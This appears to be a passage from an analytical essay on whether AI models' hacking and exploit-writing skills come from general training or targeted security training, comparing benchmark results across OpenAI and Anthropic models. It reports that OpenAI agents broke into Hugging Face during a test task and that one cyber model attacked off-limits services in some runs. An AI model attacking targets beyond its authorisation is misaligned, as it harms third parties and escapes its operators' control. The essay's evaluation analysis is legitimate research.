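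The test stayed much the same, and Epoch AI treats GPT-5 and later models as having taken the same version. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This measure can make modest improvements look large. If all the challenges were equally hard, increasing the single-attempt success rate from about 2.6 to 11 per cent would be enough to raise the score from 27 to 76. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

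OpenAI names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's better handling of long tasks as a primary cause of its gain in the cyber tests, because hacking involves trying many paths and the commands produce long logs. These logs fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained in compaction, which lets it work for longer by condensing earlier work and continuing in a new window. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the tests.

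External tests that did not make full use of compaction found no such rise. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same set of attack challenges. Both solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5 also solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and one of six hard ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of the medium challenges and none of the hard ones. Irregular judged the newer model's offensive skill "similar or slightly reduced". On METR's software tasks, the 50 per cent time horizon rose only from 2 hours 15 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, with wide margins of error. METR also tried compaction and did not find that it helped significantly, but METR had limited time to experiment.

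Most of the rise from 27 to 76 per cent therefore probably came from the ability to work for longer and from test settings that allowed it. That still fits Anthropic's explanation, which includes autonomy as well as code and reasoning, but it's much weaker evidence that better programming alone produces better hacking.

OpenAI's cyber ranges offer some evidence that doesn't depend on compaction. On the four scenarios with results for every model, the coding model did better than the general model in both generations. GPT-5-Codex passed two and GPT-5 passed none, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four and GPT-5.1 passed one. But a pass may require only one success in 16 attempts, and a model that succeeds on average once in 30 attempts would then have about a 42 per cent chance of passing. In earlier tests of GPT-5, OpenAI also found that a smaller version did better on the ranges than the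 full model, probably because it tended to work for longer.

GPT-5.3-Codex offers a comparison because OpenAI trained it directly to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no material change in CTF performance from GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a set of real web application flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of OpenAI's thresholds, including the one for cyber ranges. OpenAI also combined the coding ability of one earlier model with the reasoning of another, so these results can't isolate the effect of the security training.

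### A flaw found without tools

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan found a new vulnerability in Linux with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which he ran without tools or a scaffold. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he began with a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of Linux that shares files over a network. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and asked it to look for cases where a program keeps using memory after releasing it. o3 found the known flaw in eight of 100 runs. These are the eight successes in Happe's account, so that figure refers to the known flaw rather than the new vulnerability.

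Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but another of its reports described a flaw he hadn't known about. Two network connections can share one session. If one logs off, the server releases the user's record while the other may still be reading it. To notice this, the model had to reason about two requests running at the same time. Some of o3's earlier reports had pointed out that Heelan's proposed fix for the known flaw was inadequate, because two connections could interfere with each other in the same way.

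This case rules out more alternative explanations than most benchmark scores do. o3 had no scaffold and couldn't have remembered a vulnerability that nobody had published. But Heelan helped by choosing the code and naming the type of flaw. He estimates about 50 misleading reports for each useful one. The case can't show whether OpenAI had trained o3 on security tasks.

He also ran the first test on two older models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the known flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. These results are consistent with the skill growing with general ability, but the test covered only one flaw, and a difference between three and eight successes could easily be chance.

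### Progress across 50 models

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 55 per cent of the models that Forescout, a security vendor, tested in 2025 failed basic vulnerability research, and 93 per cent failed exploit development. In 2026 Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. All completed the research tasks, and half could produce working exploits on their own.

A secret training programme at one company could not explain such broad progress. General improvement is a simpler explanation, although several developers could have added security tasks independently, as Xiaomi did openly. The size of the change is also uncertain, because the published account does not show that Forescout used the same tasks or comparable models in both years.

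Forescout also found four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that manages access to Wi-Fi networks. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already examined by hand. The models were only partly responsible for these results, because the researchers also used an agent framework built for security work and their own extensions.

### How far the other explanations go

Many security benchmarks consist of old, public material, so a high score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI's CTF challenges are public, and one benchmark in Epoch AI's index uses 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Competitions are a better test because their organisers normally write new challenges. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in elite competitions, and it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93 per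 cent of the humans. The same model had scored 27 per cent on OpenAI's set, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of skill.

Scaffolds can make a large difference too. The security company XBOW (2025) reports that GPT-5's performance more than doubled in some cases when the model ran inside XBOW's own penetration testing system. XBOW sells that system, but AISI found a similar effect in programming. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40 per cent, though the advantage has since shrunk. Comparing an old model in a basic scaffold with a new model in a good one therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of training.

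Larger token budgets are harder to separate from skill. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that more would further improve performance, especially for recent models. A weaker model may use up a large budget without making progress, so training partly improves the ability to benefit from more tokens. People also put more resources into a method when it seems promising. OpenAI describes how the security engineer Andrew MacPherson used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. His first requests failed, so he switched to a larger number of repeated prompts, and the work led to the disclosure of three more vulnerabilities. Epoch AI likewise warns that the surge in reported flaws after the launch of Mythos Preview may partly reflect the money spent looking for them.

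Test results alone can't distinguish a model that learned offensive cyber skills through programming from one that was secretly trained on thousands of attack tasks. Testers can rule out memorisation by using zero-days and new competitions, and they can keep the scaffold and the budget fixed. But a model with undisclosed security training would also find zero-days, do well in new competitions and improve under a fixed budget.

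### The experiment that would decide it

Separating these two possibilities requires varying the training itself. The experiment would start with three copies of one base model, all trained to follow instructions and use tools. The first copy would get no further training, the second would be trained on programming tasks, and the third would get the same amount of training as the second, but on a mix of programming and security tasks. All three would then take the same tests with the same scaffold and token limit.

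Suppose the three copies solved 10, 40 and 60 per cent of the attack tasks. Programming practice alone would have added 30 percentage points, and replacing part of it with security practice would have added another 20. If the second copy had instead stayed at 10 per cent while the third reached 60, the by-product explanation would have failed, at least for that model and those tasks.

Researchers could train a fourth copy on long tasks that involve little programming, such as research in large document collections. If its hacking improved as much as the second copy's, the cause would be persistence and planning more than coding skill. The results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max make this explanation plausible.

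The programming tasks would need screening for hidden security work, such as repairing an unsafe line of code. Even then, every copy would have been pre-trained on the same security writing, so the experiment could only show what later practice adds to that knowledge. Testing the effect of the security writing itself would require pre-training a second base model without it, which would be far more expensive.

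The tests should use flaws that became public only after the training data ended, and should score discovery and exploit development separately. With 100 tasks per copy, a difference between scores of 30 and 40 per cent could well be chance, because it is only about one and a half times the standard error. Tests with about 350 tasks per copy would detect a difference of that size four times out of five, and somewhat fewer tasks would be enough if the analysis compared the copies task by task.

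Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Cyber-Zero* compared models with different starting points, while *unix-ctf* trained a single model but used puzzles that already resembled hacking challenges. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) includes general-purpose and security-trained models that share a starting point, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but it does not match their other training. Its security tests also cover knowledge and reasoning about threats and weaknesses, not attacks on running software.

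A small model may also be unsuitable for this experiment. On ExploitBench, only the most recent models got further than triggering the flaws. If no copy in the experiment could write an exploit, their equal scores wouldn't show whether coding practice helps. A decisive experiment therefore needs a base model close to the strongest available, which few organisations have. One of them could run a cheaper version by leaving the security tasks out of one branch of a training run it had already planned and publishing both branches' results.

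## How much does training aimed at security add?

OpenAI has run something close to part of this experiment. In 2026 it repeatedly took a general-purpose model, trained it further on security work and compared the two versions on the same tests. The gap between their scores roughly measures how much extra security training adds to an already strong model, but it doesn't show how the general model acquired its skill.

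In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber, built on a general-purpose model called GPT-5.6 Sol. In September it released a stronger general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, and in November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts GPT-6 Cyber as the company's fourth cyber-specialised model of the year.

### The gap on ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs arbitrary code on a target in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. Among the general models, Sol scored 30.3 per cent, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra at 42.4 per cent. The technology news site TestingCatalog reports scores for two older models, 25.95 per cent for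 GPT-5.5 and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 Cyber.

| Generation | General model | Cyber-specialised model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (June 2026, apparently an earlier version of the test) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

In the two latest generations, security training added 1.8 and 6.1 percentage points, while the step from Sol to Astra, both general models, added 12.1. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Cyber by 10.3 points, less than a month after OpenAI released that model. Waiting for the next general model could therefore have given a better result than paying for extra security training in August. The score rose by 16.4 points between GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and the underlying general model improved by about three-quarters as much.

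Specialising seems to have added far more in the GPT-5.5 pair. Its scores can't be compared directly with the later ones, because OpenAI had since moved ExploitGym to a new internal implementation with hardened, isolated environments, which probably made the test harder or the scoring stricter. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5 Cyber on ExploitGym, yet the newer model's score of 32.1 per cent is lower than the older model's 39.5. The gap of 13.55 points within the June pair may still be real, so the small gain for GPT-5.6 Cyber isn't a reliable guide to what specialising can achieve.

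Chance could also explain the smallest gap, 1.8 points. If each model attempted every task once, it would take roughly 5,000 tasks to distinguish a gap that small from chance, compared with about 500 for a gap of 6.1 points and about 120 for one of 12.1 points. Comparing the models task by task would lower these numbers, but 1.8 points would still be a very small difference.

### Refusals, tokens and other differences

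OpenAI trained its Cyber models to refuse less as well as to do better work. A general model scores zero on a task it refuses, even if it could have solved it, so part of the gap in scores between the Cyber and general models may reflect willingness rather than skill.

The models differ greatly in how often they comply with requests for advanced security work. OpenAI wrote a set of such requests, which included developing exploit chains and bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of them, GPT-5.5 Cyber 57.3 per cent and Sol 1.5 per cent. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen requests to Sol, Sol's rate rose only to 2.0 per cent, so nearly all its refusals came from the model's own training.

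Sol can't have refused ExploitGym tasks at anything like that rate, because it solved 30.3 per cent of them. But refusals alone would account for its deficit of 1.8 points if it refused just 5.6 per cent of the tasks and would otherwise have solved the usual share of those. On the same assumption, Astra would have to refuse 12.6 per cent to account for its deficit of 6.1 points.

OpenAI has addressed this objection for the GPT-6 pair, claiming that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). If that is true, the specialised training did improve the model's skill, though the claim doesn't cover every task or include the size of the remaining gap on ExploitGym.

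OpenAI ran every model in its August comparison at the highest reasoning level available to the public, but GPT-5.6 Cyber tended to reason at greater length than Sol and used more tokens. The gap between them might have been smaller, or even reversed, if both had been limited to the same number of tokens.

Some of the specialised training served purposes that its 6.1-point gain in exploit score doesn't measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing a task in a test environment. The company then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this restriction, it built a version of ExploitGym that surrounds a hard task with supporting services that are easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared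 with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### Where the extra training helped

The August results for GPT-5.6 Cyber show that security training can improve one skill and leave another unchanged or slightly worse. The model beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test. In the internal test, the model starts with the current release of an open-source project and must find new vulnerabilities, demonstrate the most serious effect it can achieve and judge the severity correctly. OpenAI credits the specialised training for the internal test result.

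Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber on another internal test, in which the model searches a project that contains a known vulnerability. The test awards points for severe findings, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6 Cyber lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, its lower score is weak evidence that it is worse at finding flaws.

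The result on ExploitBench, the test built on patched V8 flaws, is harder to discount. OpenAI considers its tasks more difficult than those in ExploitGym because more of the software's defences stay on and the model receives less information about the flaw. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol, a general-purpose model, performed best and used fewer tokens per solved task. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained from Sol specifically to develop exploits, came closer with a limit of 600 turns but still did not beat it. The specialised model seems to work more slowly and therefore needs a longer run.

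The general models improved rapidly on the same benchmark. The security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's scores of 78.5 per cent for Sol and 100 per cent for Astra. A perfect score can't show how far a model exceeds the test, so OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version, according to noze. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws from training, since more material about them is available, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

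GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on CyberGym, where the model must trigger a known vulnerability, which left little room for specialised training to help. GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 85.6 per cent. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The extra training moved OpenAI's model from two points behind a rival's general model to almost two points ahead, but differences in the two companies' test settings could produce gaps of that size.

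OpenAI also gave each cyber model the same risk rating as the corresponding general model. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber both reached High, and Astra and GPT-6 Cyber both reached Critical. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Cyber had improved on some tasks for which it had "directly trained", but not enough to reach Critical, the level that the next general model reached. These ratings are coarse, so two models at the same level can differ considerably.

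### What outside testers found

Irregular tested Sol and Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the largest difference between the two models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge sets a goal that testers can verify, such as running code on a system, and Irregular plants no flaws for the model to find. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others require exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

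| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and its predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the overall rise is more reliable than the pattern across levels. The lack of any success on Elite challenges is consistent with Irregular's finding that Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

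Irregular's other tests suggest which skills improved between the models. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. These scenarios require a model to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes, so general gains in autonomy would help. On shorter exercises, the rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion. Avoiding detection depends heavily on knowing how defensive tools work, so ordinary programming practice may do little for it. This pattern fits the by-product explanation, but it would also fit if the developer had trained its models to find and exploit flaws and avoided teaching them to evade detection.

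*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports an even sharper difference on a cyber range with no planted way in. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while Sol never solved it. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain Sol's failure.

Less outside evidence exists on the effect of specialising. Riley reports that Irregular also compared GPT-6 Cyber with Astra and found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI makes the stronger claim of an advantage on most cyber tasks. Both can be true if the advantage is usually small. The improvement on long tasks is somewhat surprising, since planning and persistence look like general skills. Training on extended security work may teach a model to keep an attack on course. A model that tends to work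 longer, as GPT-5.6 Cyber did, would also gain most on tasks that reward long work.

### Security training inside general models

The comparison between 6.1 points for specialising and 12.1 for a new general model would favour the by-product explanation if Sol and Astra had received no security training of their own. But OpenAI has not published their training mix, and its preview system card for GPT-5.6 describes the data broadly as "diverse datasets".

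There are reasons to suspect that the mix includes security work. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of February 2026, directly to identify vulnerabilities. A month later it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. The card links the two models through these safeguards but doesn't establish that they shared training tasks. Still, a developer that has built good training tasks for one model has little reason to leave them out of the next. In December 2025, OpenAI had already written in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "investing in strengthening" its models as they became more capable in cybersecurity.

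Other developers have been more specific about their security training. Xiaomi rewarded MiMo-V2.6 during training for triggering specified bugs. In its 2025 post on building AI for cyber defenders, Anthropic described how a small research team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

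Sonnet 4.5 came out about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it had not explicitly trained that model's capabilities. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic may have dropped the defensive tasks from later training, or it may have been referring chiefly to exploit writing, which the team had avoided. But the earlier defensive training makes the by-product claim less convincing for vulnerability discovery than for exploit development. Even exploit development might have benefited from that training, because a model has to understand a flaw before it can exploit it.

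If the general models were already trained on security tasks, comparing them with specialised versions would understate how much security training adds. Suppose a model with no security training would score 20 per cent on ExploitGym, the security tasks in its general training raise this to 42, and a specialised version reaches 48. Specialising would appear to add only six points, although security training as a whole had added 28. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the real figures look like this. The published pairs show only what further security training adds to a model that may already have had a lot of it.

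### What small models gain

Researchers can control the training of small open models more closely. *CTF-Dojo* and *Cyber-Zero* both trained models on records of successful attempts at CTF challenges. *CTF-Dojo* collected its records by running agents on working challenges, while *Cyber-Zero* had language models reconstruct plausible attempts from published walkthroughs, without running the challenges. Among several comparisons, the largest gain in scores was 11.6 percentage points for *CTF-Dojo*, which used only 486 records, and 13.1 points for *Cyber-Zero*.

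These are large gains for models that started low, but a few hundred examples can't teach a model much about how operating systems and compilers work. More likely, they teach it to use what it already knows, for instance by running the right tool, reading the output and trying something else after a failure. OpenAI's strongest general models have already learned these habits from other long tasks, so the same training would probably add less.

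CTF challenges also suit this training unusually well because they tend to follow recognisable patterns. A model can improve at them without becoming much better at attacking real-world software. Tests of Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, the security-trained model built on Llama-3.1-8B, don't show whether security training improves that ability, because they didn't include attacks on running software.

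### Is targeted training still underused?

The gains from security training may be modest so far because little effort has gone into it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper from February 2026, argues that defenders need agents with offensive skill and should train them for it instead of relying on fixed workflows around existing models. If the paper is right, current results understate what security training could do.

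Some of the results support this view. *CTF-Dojo* got a substantial gain from fewer than 500 examples, and OpenAI's advantage from specialising grew from 1.8 to 6.1 points between its last two generations. The 6.1 points would be impressive if GPT-6 Cyber's extra training was a tiny fraction of Astra's, but OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used for specialising, so nobody outside the company can work out the gain per unit of computing power.

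The strongest evidence on the other side is that GPT-5.6 Cyber did not beat Sol on ExploitBench, a hard exploit test, with a limit of 300 turns. If strong models lacked only more exploit training, it should have beaten Sol even within that limit. Astra, which is not a specialised model, did far better than Sol. The changes OpenAI made between Sol and Astra seem to have helped more than the extra training that produced GPT-5.6 Cyber.

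The by-product explanation concerns how general models reached their present level of hacking skill, so it could hold even if targeted training could still add a lot. In that case, general training would set only a minimum for a strong model, and a determined developer, or anyone able to train an open-weight model further, could go beyond it. The minimum may already be high. Astra's ExploitGym score is 87 per cent of GPT-6 Cyber's, so a developer that skipped only the specialised training would keep most of the measured skill. How much would remain if the developer also removed the security tasks from general training depends on the training mix, which OpenAI has kept private.

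## Why did exploit writing seem to appear suddenly?

Exploit writing went from almost absent to common between two Anthropic models announced about two months apart. Carlini and colleagues measured the jump in two experiments. One used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in version 148. The models had to write exploits for these flaws that worked in a JavaScript shell, a program that runs the engine without the rest of the browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, but did not complete the exploit.

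The other experiment covered about a thousand open-source projects with roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Each model got one run per entry point, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

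Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the counts for the two lowest tiers overlap. At tier 5, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten in 7,000 runs, or one in 700. The real increase at tier 5 could be anywhere from modest to very large, even though it looks like a new ability, because a model with no successes in 7,000 runs could have a true success rate as high as three in 7,000.

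The jump was smaller on other tests. On ExploitGym's 898 known flaws, with a limit of two hours per task, Opus 4.6 wrote 15 working exploits and Mythos Preview wrote 157. Those figures count only exploits that used the intended flaw. Including exploits that reached the goal through another flaw raises the totals to 36 and 226. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 recently attacked smart contracts, scoring each model by how much money it could steal in simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next-best model. Depending on the test, its lead was 90-fold, tenfold, sixfold or less than twofold. A single change in skill would not normally produce such different ratios unless the tests magnified it to different degrees.

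### Small gains multiply over many steps

An exploit usually fails if any part of it fails. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes modern exploitation as chaining several building blocks and getting past one defence after another. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each one independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

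| Success at each step | 5 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 97% | 86% | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% | 37% |

On a five-step task, an increase in a model's success rate per step from 90 to 97 per cent looks gradual. On a 32-step task, the same increase takes the model from nearly always failing to succeeding more than a third of the time. A rise from 90 to 91 per cent per step adds only 1.5 percentage points to the 32-step success rate, while a rise from 98 to 99 adds 20. A developer could therefore improve its models steadily for years and see almost no progress on a long task until the last few percentage points of per-step success.

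One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the steps were independent and equally hard, those results would correspond to success rates of 98.4 and 96.3 per cent per step. A difference of about two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts each, the gap in completed attacks could also be due to chance.

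The same arithmetic makes the Firefox jump look smaller. Anthropic says only that there were several hundred attempts. If there were 500, and each exploit took 32 steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 84 to 97 per cent. That is far less dramatic than a 90-fold increase, but the model would still have failed at about a fifth as many steps as before, a large improvement for two months.

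Compounding also helps explain why models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Finding a flaw depends on fewer steps all succeeding, and a model that guesses wrong can drop the guess and look elsewhere. An exploit writer who makes a wrong assumption about the memory layout may have to discard everything built on it.

### Retries and hard barriers

Real steps aren't independent, mainly because an agent can try again. A model whose attempts at each step succeed 90 per cent of the time would complete a 32-step task 3 per cent of the time without retries. If it notices every failure and gets one equally good second attempt at each step, it fails a step only 1 per cent of the time. Its success on the whole task rises to 72 per cent, although it is no better at any single attempt. A model that had only learned to notice and undo its mistakes could therefore appear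 to have learned to write exploits.

To recover from a failed exploit attempt, a model must recognise the failure, go back to an earlier state and try something different. All three steps are easier in a sealed test environment, where a crashed program restarts, than in an attack on somebody else's machine.

A case from April 2026 suggests that much of what Opus 4.6 lacked was the ability to recover from dead ends. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how Mohan Pedhapati, a researcher at the security company, used the model to attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283. The resulting exploit opened the computer's calculator, the usual harmless proof that an attacker's code can run. Pedhapati says he didn't explain V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, or teach the model any exploitation techniques.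 He spent about 20 hours noticing when it was going in circles, ending hopeless sessions and steering it elsewhere. The target was also easier than most. Discord's main window lacked a sandbox, so the exploit needed only two flaws instead of the three that a better-protected program would have required.

Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote an exploit for a recent version of Chrome from start to finish with limited nudges, Pedhapati reports in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the targets differed and the models came from different companies, but it does suggest that models can come to need less human help over several months while their unaided success rate stays near zero.

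Persistence doesn't overcome every obstacle. One version of ExploitBench prompts models to continue if they stop too early. Across both versions, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw under the same conditions, with or without the prompts, though one did on two flaws, only with a proprietary scaffold. The prompts didn't get the other models reliably past the V8 sandbox.

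A single barrier like this can make progress look abrupt even if the model handles every other step well. If 31 steps each succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and the last succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the whole exploit works less than once in a hundred attempts. If the last step's success rate rises to 80 per cent, the exploit works more than two-thirds of the time. In this case the underlying skill has changed sharply, but only at one step. The Firefox and ExploitBench results probably reflect both processes, and nobody has published the step-by-step success rates needed to tell them apart.

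### An older dispute about emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps in language models' abilities for years before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was two- and three-digit arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring rules explained some of this, because a test that accepts only an exactly correct answer gives no credit for getting closer.

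Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made that suspicion their main argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each digit of a number right with probability p, its chance of getting every digit right is p raised to the number of digits, the same formula as for exploits. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth rise. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

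The point about test size applies to Opus 4.6. If its true success rate at exploiting the Firefox flaws was one in 250, a test with 20 attempts would have recorded no successes 92 per cent of the time, and evaluators might have concluded that it couldn't write such exploits at all. They found that it sometimes could because they ran several hundred attempts.

Their argument is less convincing as reassurance about security. A nearly correct sum is still useful for measuring progress, but an exploit that completes 31 of 32 steps doesn't give an attacker control unless the attacker can finish it by hand, as Pedhapati's 20 hours of help illustrate. The all-or-nothing score otherwise measures the outcome that matters to the owner of the machine. Smooth underlying progress would make the danger easier to predict, but it wouldn't reduce it.

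An early example of apparently sudden hacking ability comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on 15 known flaws. When given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of them, while the other models tested, including GPT-3.5 and eight open models, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7 per cent. Fang and colleagues called this an emergent capability, but 15 flaws is a very small sample. The test also included no models between GPT-4 and the much weaker ones, so a gradual rise in ability would have given the same result.

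Agents soon scored lower on a harder test. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Fang's, reported that the best agent exploited up to 13 per cent of 40 critical flaws in web applications. By early 2026, OpenAI's coding models scored around 90 per cent on the same benchmark. The figures aren't strictly comparable because, as Epoch AI notes, OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 tasks and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. Withholding that information should make the tasks harder, so the rise is probably real.

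Later research on emergence partly supported each side. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models' average error at predicting text during pre-training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a threshold, and then rose. This happened even under scoring rules that gave partial credit, so the choice of metric can't explain every jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared dozens of public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against general ability. Weaker models' results could be used to predict those of stronger ones. An ability can look absent for a long time and still be predictable, provided that some of the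 weaker models have begun to improve at it.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Mythos Preview was better at cyber tasks than earlier progress would have predicted, according to Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI. This index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If the old trend had continued, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April.

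The index puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch AI can track progress from the old CTF puzzles to ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The index also adjusts for impossible tasks. Up to 40 per cent of the ExploitGym flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so exploiting 65 per cent of the set counts as a perfect score.

How suddenly a skill seems to appear depends most on the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Epoch AI explains on its page about the general index that a small gain in ability raises the score a lot when the curve is steep. For example, two models that are five points below and five points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 38 and 62 per cent if the steepness in the index's formula were 0.1, but 5 and 95 per cent if it were 0.6. The gap in ability is the same, but on the steeper benchmark one model looks incapable and the other nearly perfect. Long tasks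 in which every step must succeed tend to have steep curves, so a seven-month lead can look like a new skill.

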